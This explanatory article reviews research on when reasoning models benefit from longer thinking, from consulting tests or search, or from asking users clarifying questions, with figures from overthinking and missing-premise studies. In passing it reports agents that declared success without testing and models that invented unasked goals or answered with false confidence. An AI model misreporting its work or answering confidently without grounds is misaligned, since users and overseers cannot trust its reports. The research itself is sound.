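# When a reasoning model should think longer and when it should ask the user

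## The choice between thinking, asking and acting

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. This written work is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Given a difficult or vague request, the model can reason for longer, ask the user a question, or act on its best guess. Each option suits some requests and is wasteful or risky on others. More reasoning may help with a long calculation, but it cannot reveal which of two colleagues called Sam the user wants to email.

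### How reasoning models come to reason at length

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that answers at once has very few tokens for working out the answer. Some years ago, engineers noticed that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" improved results on hard problems. Reasoning models go further, because their training rewards any reasoning that leads to correct answers.

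Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe this training for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. They used a template instructing the model to write its reasoning before its final answer. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the format was right, not on the content of the reasoning.

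Reinforcement learning turns these rewards into changes in the model. In DeepSeek's method the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training program scores each attempt against the others:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce text like that in the correct attempts. If checking a result or starting again tends to produce correct answers, the model comes to do these things more often.

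The model in this experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began with 15.6% of problems correct on a 2024 American mathematics competition and ended with 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although it was not rewarded for length. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median response of two smaller models became shorter during similar training.

Every problem in this sort of training has a known answer, so a reply that asked for more information would earn nothing for correctness, just like a wrong answer. DeepSeek followed this stage with training on general helpfulness before releasing the finished model, R1, so the reward alone does not determine how a finished model will treat a vague request.

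### Two ways to spend more computation

Test-time compute is the computation that a model spends on a request after training. The two main ways to spend more of it are to write a longer trace and to make several separate attempts and combine them, for instance by taking the most common answer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) calls these the sequential and parallel axes. When Guo and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

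Extra computation costs money and brings uneven gains. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five low-cost reasoning models and measured the cost of every call in dollars. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with a single attempt at each, for about 5 cents a problem. It solved 48 when it criticized and revised its answer, for about 10 cents, and 52 when it wrote three answers and picked one, for about 18 cents. Each method ran only once per problem, so a difference of two problems could easily be chance.

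On programming problems, picking one of three answers lowered the five models' scores by 8.6 percentage points on average. Much of this loss occurred because the selection step sometimes returned no program. Keeping the first available program in those cases produced a gain of 3.6 points instead. Extra attempts help only if at least one is right and the system selects it.

### What each option costs

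Thinking uses tokens, which cost money and take time to generate. Asking takes the user's attention, and the task may have to wait for a reply. Acting on a guess is usually quickest, but the result may be wrong.

The harm from a wrong guess depends heavily on the task. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions given to deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. The resulting reports met the original need less well than reports for the complete questions, but their citations were about as accurate. When the agent guesses wrong, the user gets a well-supported report on the wrong question and may notice only after reading it. The user then has to work out what went wrong, rewrite the request and run the research again.

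Other mistakes are harder to undo. In the app workflows that Yang and colleagues tested, an agent's actions changed its surroundings, so the researchers could not discard a bad attempt and sample another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most wrong guesses in that setting probably lead to rework, but a small number do lasting damage.

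OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats the choice as a weighing of these costs. A model should compare the likely cost of a mistake with the cost of the user's time and of the delay. It should also look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web before it turns to the user. Some of OpenAI's examples show where it draws the line:

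- If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that it can cover another Rochester.
- If a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team, unless earlier context settles it, or else cover all of them.
- If a developer wants code translated from Python to JavaScript and has asked for only code in return, the model should pick a sensible runtime environment and get on with it.

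The Rochester reply is a compromise between asking and acting, since the model answers but states its assumption. This works well for a short answer, which the user can correct in a few seconds. It worked less well for the research agents. In three of four conditions, Wen and colleagues found that reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. They suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, which would mean that stating the assumption did not itself cause the greater loss. Even so, it did not make up for the missing detail.

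### One problem with and without a missing fact

Suppose a model is asked how far James runs in a week if he runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. A model that gets this wrong has made a mistake, and it might well correct it by checking its work.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted the 60 metres from this problem for an experiment in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. James now runs 9 sprints of unknown length d, so his weekly distance is 9d, which is 360 metres if each sprint is 40 metres and 900 metres if each is 100. Repeating the multiplication only gives 9d again, but many reasoning models write much longer traces when they meet a gap like this. A guess of 100 metres is reasonable, because that is a standard race distance, but it could be wrong. Asking the user how long each sprint is would supply the missing number.

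Fan and colleagues define such cases formally. Let Q be a question and P a set of premises, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that resolve Q and follow logically from P. Take one premise away and call the smaller set P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the bars stand for the number of answers in the set. With all its premises, the sprint problem has one answer, 540 metres. Without the sprint length, many distances are possible but none of them follows from what remains, so the set is empty and the number is 0. The definition also covers a question that is left with several valid answers.

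This definition works well for mathematics, where the complete question has exactly one answer, but not for a request for a birthday poem, which has many good answers however much the user explains. It also leaves out probability. People often omit details because the listener can guess them, and models can often guess them too. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model answered roughly 60 to 70% of a set of medical questions correctly from incomplete information. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had all the information it needed.

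### Four reasons a request can be difficult

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses variables and constraints to describe a request that is missing a fact. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. The answer is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₁ = 1. The request doesn't give x₀, so one question is enough. Huang and colleagues extend the idea to problems missing several facts, where k is the smallest number of facts that is sure to settle the answer. If the sprint problem left out both the length of a sprint and the number of sprints in a session, k would be 2.

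When the user's intention is ambiguous, the question has more than one reading, and the model could answer any of them. If James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, "How far does James run?" could mean 180 metres in a session or 540 in a week. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three film versions. When there are only two or three readings, a model can sometimes answer them all instead of asking the user which one they meant.

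A request can be clear and still leave out the user's preferences about the result, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and looked at how the researchers rewrote their questions after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final question added something the first had lacked. It added a limit on scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37% and a preference in 33%, with some overlap. Three people are a very small sample, but in a later experiment with far more questions, removing preferences usually did less damage than removing scope or terminology.

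Some problems are hard but fully specified. OpenAI includes a competition problem about the smallest sphere that can hold any rectangular box with a volume of 23 and a surface area of 54. The statement is complete, so asking the user would achieve nothing, but more computation might help.

Li and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing facts and treat ambiguity separately, while Wen and colleagues use it for gaps in scope, terminology and preferences. In the broad sense, a request is underspecified if it leaves out something needed to determine the right response. This definition covers the first three cases but not the fourth.

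In real work, agents stop to consult the user for a mix of reasons. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its programming agent, to see why the agent stopped. In 35% of turns it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 21% to get test results or diagnostic information, in 13% to clarify a vague request and in 12% to get passwords or other access. In another 11% it asked for approval, which it may need even when it knows exactly what the user wants. Claude sorted the turns into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

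### Abstaining and asking

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to cover replies that admit ignorance, hedge or ask for clarification. The "abstain rate" of Fan and colleagues likewise counts both replies that decline to answer and replies that request the missing information.

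Faced with the incomplete sprint problem, a model could correctly reply that the distance is impossible to determine, or it could ask "How long is each sprint?" Both replies count as abstention, but only the question moves the task forward. The other reply leaves the user to work out what to do next. A model can therefore have a high abstain rate without ever asking anything. Sometimes abstaining is right and asking is pointless, for example when nobody knows the answer.

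Asking takes an extra skill, because the model has to identify which fact is missing. Li and colleagues gave models a list of possible questions and had them choose one that would make the problem solvable. The best models of early 2025 did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They had difficulty even with some problems that they could solve when no facts were missing.

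Su and Cardie tested ten models, all now old, on factual questions that were often ambiguous, and counted answers, refusals and clarifying questions separately. Typically, more than 95% of responses contained an answer. Refusals were very rare, and even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most identified more than half of the ambiguous ones, though they also wrongly flagged many clear ones.

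The evidence that follows should let a reader judge whether more reasoning can settle a given request and whether a question is worth interrupting the user. It also bears on which question to ask and when, whether training a model to reason makes it ask less, and how developers can train and test a model to ask well.

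## What more thinking can and cannot supply

A model that reasons for longer can draw only on the user's request, any earlier conversation, and what it learned in training. By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, reasoning cannot add information about a missing fact beyond what these sources contain. This limit is strict when only the user knows the fact. Longer reasoning can help much more when the model has the fact in some form but has not yet recalled it or worked it out.

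### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity Z can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss with a certain result has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between Z and some evidence X is the average fall in the entropy of Z when one learns X:

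I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Let Z be the user's intention, X the prompt (everything the user has given the model) and T the reasoning trace. The intention affects the prompt and the prompt affects the trace, but the intention has no other route to the trace. Under that condition,

I(Z; T) ≤ I(Z; X)

The reasoning trace carries no more information about the user's intention than the prompt does. A model's word choices are partly random, but this randomness is unrelated to what the user wants, so it adds no information about it.

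Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, prove a closely related result about mathematics tutoring. Suppose a pupil writes that (−2)² is −4. The pupil may have squared 2 and then put the minus sign in front, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Let Z be the pupil's actual mistake and X the problem together with the pupil's answer. If a tutoring model writes its trace from X alone, then

I(Z; T | X) = 0

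Someone who already has X therefore learns nothing more about the pupil by reading the trace, however plausible its explanation. Xu and Yu also show that the chance of a wrong diagnosis is at least 1 − π, where π is the probability of the likeliest explanation given X. If there are only two possible explanations and they are equally likely, the tutor will be wrong at least half the time. Asking the pupil for (−3)² would help, because the first mistake gives −9 and the second −6. These results are purely mathematical. Xu and Yu withdrew their performance figures and have not yet run their planned classroom study.

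### A request for a quarterly report

Suppose a user asks for "the first-quarter report" at a company whose fiscal year starts in July. The first quarter could be January to March or July to September. If the two meanings are equally likely and nothing in the prompt favours either, then H(Z) is 1 bit and I(Z; X) is 0, so I(Z; T) is also 0.

The effect on accuracy is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that the model settles on the calendar quarter after however much thought. The user means the calendar quarter half the time, regardless of what the model chooses, so

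P(right) = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

The model is right half the time whether it writes ten tokens or ten thousand. Taking the most common answer from several attempts doesn't help either. If all nine attempts choose the calendar quarter, that shows the model prefers that reading, but the chance that it is right is still one half.

Most real prompts contain some evidence. Imagine that the user also mentions a board meeting in October, and that 80% of people who would write this prompt mean the fiscal quarter. A model that assumes calendar quarters out of habit will be right 20% of the time. If it thinks about the date of the meeting, it can choose the fiscal quarter and be right 80% of the time. More thinking can't reduce the error rate below 1 − π, which is now 0.2. About 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, and a clear reply to "Calendar or fiscal?" would remove all of it. Whether a 20% risk of error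 justifies the interruption depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much the question would inconvenience the user.

### What a limited reasoner can use

Thinking helps with mathematics despite the inequality. The complete sprint problem has only one answer, 540 metres, so in the classical sense the prompt already contains all the information about it, but a model that hasn't done the multiplication still lacks the answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation. The paper points out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, likewise reached superhuman strength from the rules alone.

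*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that accounts for the reader's computational limits. Its example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. The classical measure counts as much information about the plans in the encrypted message as in the plain text, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted message.

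To capture the difference, they fix a set V of prediction methods that the reasoner is able to use. They then define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. The penalty is larger the less probability a prediction gives to the true value. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ stands for having no evidence. If t is the decryption procedure, then

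I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

By this measure, computation can create information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for the classical measure. A reasoning trace can work like decryption, turning a hard problem into a form from which the model can easily extract the answer.

Thinking can bring out evidence that is hard to see in a prompt, but it does not help the model whose prompt contains no evidence about the quarterly report. Xu and colleagues also prove that if X is independent of Y, the usable information is zero for every choice of V, and the same is true of anything the model computes from X.

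### What thought can draw from the weights

The chain from intention to prompt to trace leaves out the model's weights, which hold facts about the world and patterns in what people usually mean. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, include them in a bound for a model that reviews its own work:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; (W, X))

Here A is the correct result, R is the review, W is the weights and X is the prompt. For instance, a model might recall when a well-known company's fiscal year begins. It would then have the right dates for a fiscal quarter, but it still wouldn't know whether this user wants one.

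Thinking can help a model recall much of the knowledge stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without that text, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without thinking. With thinking, models trained to reason recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most about 20%.

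Thinking can help a model answer factual questions even when they need no chain of deductions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the traces of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On 1,000 factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. The extra computation therefore helped by itself, but the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens. Real traces helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts before answering. When it invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

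Making a model reason for longer helps much less than getting it to reason in the first place. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without search. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1% with minimal reasoning to 41.4% at the next setting. Beyond that point, most models gained little or nothing. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy.

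Longer reasoning also led some models to answer when they should have declined. The researchers had told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, it had declined to answer when it reasoned for less time. In one trace, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of the year without any new evidence, and its answer was wrong. Two other models made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, but mostly because they declined more often.

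Zhao and colleagues also derive a bound for facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. If there are m equally likely answers and the weights hold information I about the right one, then

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday with 365 possible dates and I = 0, the bound gives an error rate of at least 88%. The actual rate for a random guess is 99.7%, so the bound is rather loose. With two possible answers, the bound falls to zero and is useless, so the exact result from Xu and Yu suits the quarterly report better.

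The same researchers distinguish cases where a model needs more computation from cases where it needs more information. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. Working out which of the two it needs is a separate problem for the model.

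### Facts from tests and websites

The search tool supplied facts without the model having to ask the user. Li and Shi compared this kind of outside help with internal computation on 15 hard programming tasks. All the methods used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had the same token budget. One method reasoned for longer. Another wrote several programs and picked the best using the same tests that determined the final score, so it always picked a correct program if it had written one. The other two ran a program against the tests, passed any failures back to the model and had it revise the program. One of these used a single agent, and the other split the work between a writer and a reviewer. The table shows the share of tasks each method solved.

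| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Best of several programs | 80.0% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| Single agent with test results | 57.8% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Writer and reviewer with test results | 62.2% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

Writing several programs worked best with the smallest budget, presumably because there was little room for revision. With the largest budget, this approach still produced no passing program for two tasks. Feedback can help with such tasks, because a failed test shows the input, the expected output and what the program produced instead. The model can then find and correct a mistake it had overlooked.

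The gap between reasoning and feedback is less certain than it looks in the table. Li and Shi ran the reasoning method only once, and when they gave more of the budget to thinking, it solved 13 of the 15 tasks, as many as perfect selection. In a separate comparison, also with one run per method, Claude improved from 10 tasks to 13 by rereading its own code without test results. With test results it improved from 11 to 14, and rereading alone used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Much of the improvement evidently needed no outside information, and the clearer advantage of the tests was that Claude used fewer tokens.

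The tests also decided the final score, so the model was revising with partial knowledge of how it would be scored. If a task description didn't say how to handle some unusual case, a failed test would have shown the model what the task's author wanted, much as a user's reply might.

The main result did hold for other models and tasks. With the writer and reviewer, GPT-5 went from 80% to 100% on the same 15 tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B went from 71.1% to 93.3%. On 32 new tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 went from solving 29 to solving all 32. But that model dates from May 2025, and newer models would probably solve more of these tasks on the first attempt, leaving less for feedback to improve.

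Web agents, which click and type on websites, offer a second comparison. An agent booking a hotel can think at length about the first one it finds, but it has to open other pages to learn whether there is a better one. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 62 tasks on simulated websites. Whenever the agent said it had finished, the researchers prompted it to check again and let it take further actions. Its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%, a gain of roughly three tasks. When they spent similar amounts of computation on longer thinking before each action, success levelled off at about 26%. Sampling several possible actions at each step helped least.

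Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the new information that each action brings, but their own example suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When prompted to check again, the agent noticed that it had only found the address on the page, although its task was to change it. It could have learned this by rereading the instructions. With too many checks, the agent sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

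Training gave better results than prompting. One agent was trained with a limit on its number of actions that rose gradually from 10 to 30. On a benchmark of real websites, its success rate was 64.8%, compared with 55.8% for the untrained model, and it wrote less reasoning before each action than it had at the start of training. An agent trained with a limit of 30 from the beginning reached only 45.2%, because it tended to wander through pages aimlessly.

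### Facts that only the user has

None of these experiments measured the benefit of asking a user. Their feedback came from tests, search results and web pages, which a model can easily consult many times. A user may take an hour to reply, give a vague answer or not know. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from a user's reply, since the reply is new evidence about the intention, but the inequality doesn't show how much real replies improve the result.

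Outside evidence also has to include the fact the model needs. When Li and Shi gave the reviewer the output of a program that checks how code is written without running it, Claude solved no more tasks than when it only reread the code, because the bugs appeared only when the code ran. On presentation slides, a reviewer that worked from screenshots made the layout worse, because the screenshots cut off anything that ran past the edge of the slide.

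For the quarterly report, a model with access to the user's files could look through earlier reports before asking. If they all used fiscal quarters, that would be good evidence that the user meant July to September. If half used fiscal quarters and half used calendar quarters, with no pattern, the two readings would still be equally likely, and the model would have to ask or guess.

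## What overthinking studies have found

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Researchers use the word for two different faults. A model may keep checking an answer it already has to a complete problem, or it may keep searching for an answer when the problem lacks a fact needed to determine one. Stopping sooner would fix the first fault, but to fix the second, the model also has to notice that a fact is missing and ask about it.

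### Early studies of complete problems

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that early reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary language models to add 2 and 3. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901, giving 13 solutions in total, some of which converted the numbers to binary or Roman numerals. On three sets of mathematics problems, when QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time.

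Most of the waste was on easy problems. On primary-school problems, QwQ used more than four times as many tokens as Llama 3.3, an ordinary model from Meta, and solved 96.9% of them, compared with Llama's 95.6%. On competition problems, it again used more than four times as many tokens, but solved 93.0%, compared with Llama's 75.4%. The two models differ in other ways, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes the opposite fault in QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which often dropped a promising approach to a hard problem too early and started another.

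In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair faults in real software. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the software. Some agents kept planning without acting, some issued a chain of commands without waiting for the first result, and some gave up or declared success without testing anything. Another model scored 4,018 agent runs for this behaviour, and models with higher scores repaired fewer faults. This is only a correlation, and a hard fault could cause both long planning and failure. However, OpenAI's o1 repaired more faults at high reasoning effort (29.1%) than at low effort (21.0%), at 3.5 times the cost.

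### Reasoning past a correct answer

Extra reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens. They split each reasoning trace into steps, cut it off after each step, and added a sentence that made the model answer immediately. This produced a series of answers for every problem, including one from before the reasoning began.

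If the model reaches the correct answer and still has it at the end, Caldarella and colleagues call the steps after the first correct answer verbose overthinking. If the final answer is wrong, they call it harmful overthinking. Let H be the share of problems with harmful overthinking. A system that always stopped at the first correct answer would then have an accuracy of

best possible accuracy = actual accuracy + H

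The table shows the results for two open models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the 2025 American mathematics competition.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, science | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, science | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, mathematics | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

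Reasoning helped the models a great deal in every row. The last column shows how much they might gain by stopping at their first correct answer, but no system can achieve this gain in practice, because identifying that answer requires the answer key.

The last column probably also overstates what the models knew, because a trace with a hundred steps gives the model a hundred chances to be right. Ten independent random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A model's successive answers aren't independent guesses, but a model that wavers between options may give the right answer at some point without any good reason to prefer it.

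Caldarella and colleagues found some evidence that the correct answers models abandon are not all lucky guesses. They tested five small models on questions about images. Among questions that a model had answered correctly at some point, it ended with a wrong answer on 24% of those with free-form answers and 11% of those with multiple-choice answers. If the correct answers were all lucky guesses, the multiple-choice rate should be higher, because guessing right is easier with only a few options. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

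A practical rule is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for several steps. When the rule required five unchanged steps, the average trace on the image questions shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The rule did not prevent the harmful cases.

On some demanding tasks, newer models still benefit from more effort. In *AutoformBench* (2026), researchers had models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. When they reran four models at lower effort settings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash completed substantially fewer tasks, Claude Opus 5 slightly fewer and Claude Fable 5 about as many. The researchers lowered the Claude models only to "high" but the other two to "medium", so the comparison doesn't show that Claude models need less thought.

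### Sharing a budget across an exam

When a model has several problems to solve, time spent on one leaves less for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models, including preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, handle this trade-off. They gave each model mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a stated number of points for each question and one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The model could take the questions in any order, skip some or return to them later.

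A sensible strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token. If a question is worth v points and the model needs w tokens to solve it, its value density is

δ = v / w

or zero if the model can't solve it. A 10-point question that takes 2,000 tokens offers 5 points per thousand tokens. A 12-point question that takes 8,000 tokens offers only 1.5, so it should usually wait. To estimate w, the researchers had each model try every question separately with a budget of up to 40,960 tokens.

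The models mostly worked through the exam in the order of the questions, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when the model worked on it. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was 0.00 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions that models chose to work on overlapped 59% with those of highest value density, the same as random selection would give. About 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the larger budget.

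Longer exams made the problem worse. The five older open models made a substantial attempt at 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams. The two DeepSeek-V4 models also scored 16 to 19 points lower when exams began with the hardest questions, which were worth the fewest points, than when they began with the easiest, which were worth the most.

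Telling the models to plan how to use the budget raised the older models' coverage of the longest exams from 40% to 54%. They spread their tokens more evenly but didn't favour the questions worth more points. On these exams, all seven models scored lower with a shared budget than when each question had its own equal share, by 5.0 points on average. Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of handling 20 problems in one prompt. On five-question exams, the shared budget gave slightly better scores.

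The models couldn't calculate value density exactly because they didn't know in advance how many tokens a question would take. The prompt did give the points, but the models made little use of them. A model that keeps working on a question it can't solve while easier points remain may well also keep working on a request that lacks a fact it needs.

### Problems with a missing premise

The 2025 study in which Fan and colleagues removed the length of James's sprints measured this directly. The researchers built four sets of problems that nobody could solve as stated:

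- A program generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b).
- For 300 primary-school problems, they swapped the questions around. One problem describes Paco's cookies and then asks how many pencils "she" has.
- From 582 school word problems, including the sprint problem, they removed one of the two or three numerical conditions. People then checked the results and discarded any problem that was still solvable.
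- From 58 competition problems, they removed a necessary premise by hand.

The table shows the average number of tokens in a response and the abstain rate. GPT-4o is an ordinary language model, and the other three are reasoning models.

| Problem set | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 338 tokens, 70.0% | 1,123 tokens, 78.0% | 1,025 tokens, 76.0% | 4,757 tokens, 6.0% |
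| Swapped questions | 122 tokens, 96.3% | 581 tokens, 99.0% | 1,299 tokens, 93.0% | 1,996 tokens, 84.3% |
| School problems | 202 tokens, 46.9% | 838 tokens, 55.7% | 1,516 tokens, 23.7% | 3,246 tokens, 16.5% |
| Competition problems | 487 tokens, 15.4% | 4,189 tokens, 30.8% | 3,772 tokens, 11.5% | 7,268 tokens, 3.8% |

The researchers could compare each incomplete school or competition problem with its original. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete school problems and 2.6 times as many after the researchers removed a number. GPT-4o's responses hardly changed, averaging 212 tokens on complete problems and 202 on incomplete ones.

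The extra text in DeepSeek-R1's responses was mostly guesses and second thoughts. It used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response on the incomplete school problems, versus about 4 times on the complete ones. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens before answering 2.

OpenAI's o1 is an exception to the pattern of long reasoning and few abstentions. Its responses to the school problems also more than doubled in length when a number was missing, from 348 tokens to 838. Yet it abstained on 55.7% of them, more than any other model in the study, and it abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets. A long trace therefore doesn't prevent a model from recognizing that it can't answer. Testing whether reasoning training itself makes models abstain less requires comparing the same model before and after training.

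All of these models are long superseded, so their exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones behave. Abstain rates on incomplete problems also need to be compared with those on complete ones. Google's Gemma 2 abstained on 38.5% of the incomplete competition problems, the highest rate, but also on 11.5% of the complete versions. Some of its apparent successes may therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer hard questions.

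### Missing goals and invented questions

A problem can also lack a question. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of gap with CRITIC-math, a dataset that has 1,311 incomplete problems for testing. One original problem says that a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute and asks for its speed in inches per second, which is 20 × 12 / 60 = 4. The missing-premise version leaves out the speed, and the missing-goal version leaves out the question.

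The study tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Plus, Claude 3.7, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini with two prompts. The implicit prompt contained only the problem, while the explicit prompt also told the model to ask a clarifying question if it needed information. The table shows how often the five models asked a question on problems based on a standard competition set.

| Type of problem | Implicit prompt | Explicit prompt |
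|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 21–34% | 49–56% |
| Missing goal | 4–35% | 35–58% |
| Complete | 0–0.4% | 0–2.5% |

One sentence of instruction greatly increased the number of useful questions and caused few needless ones. Many of the failures with the implicit prompt must have come from a habit of answering, since the same models could find the gap when told they could ask. With the explicit prompt, they still missed about half of the incomplete problems. On problems from a harder source, they also asked questions about 4–8% of the complete ones. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) likewise warns that models that abstain reliably may answer fewer complete questions.

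When the goal was missing, the models usually invented one and solved for it. Given only the bicycle's speed, a model might correctly calculate that the bicycle travels 1,200 feet in an hour, though the user never asked for that distance. Huang and colleagues could read the traces of only two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus. In more than 90% of the cases where these models failed to ask for a missing goal, the trace contained a goal the model had invented.

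Models invented missing goals without much extra reasoning. With the implicit prompt, traces that ended without a question were 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as those for complete problems. A developer who looked only for unusually long traces would miss nearly all of these failures. Traces were longer when a premise was missing, because the models tried out assumptions about the absent fact.

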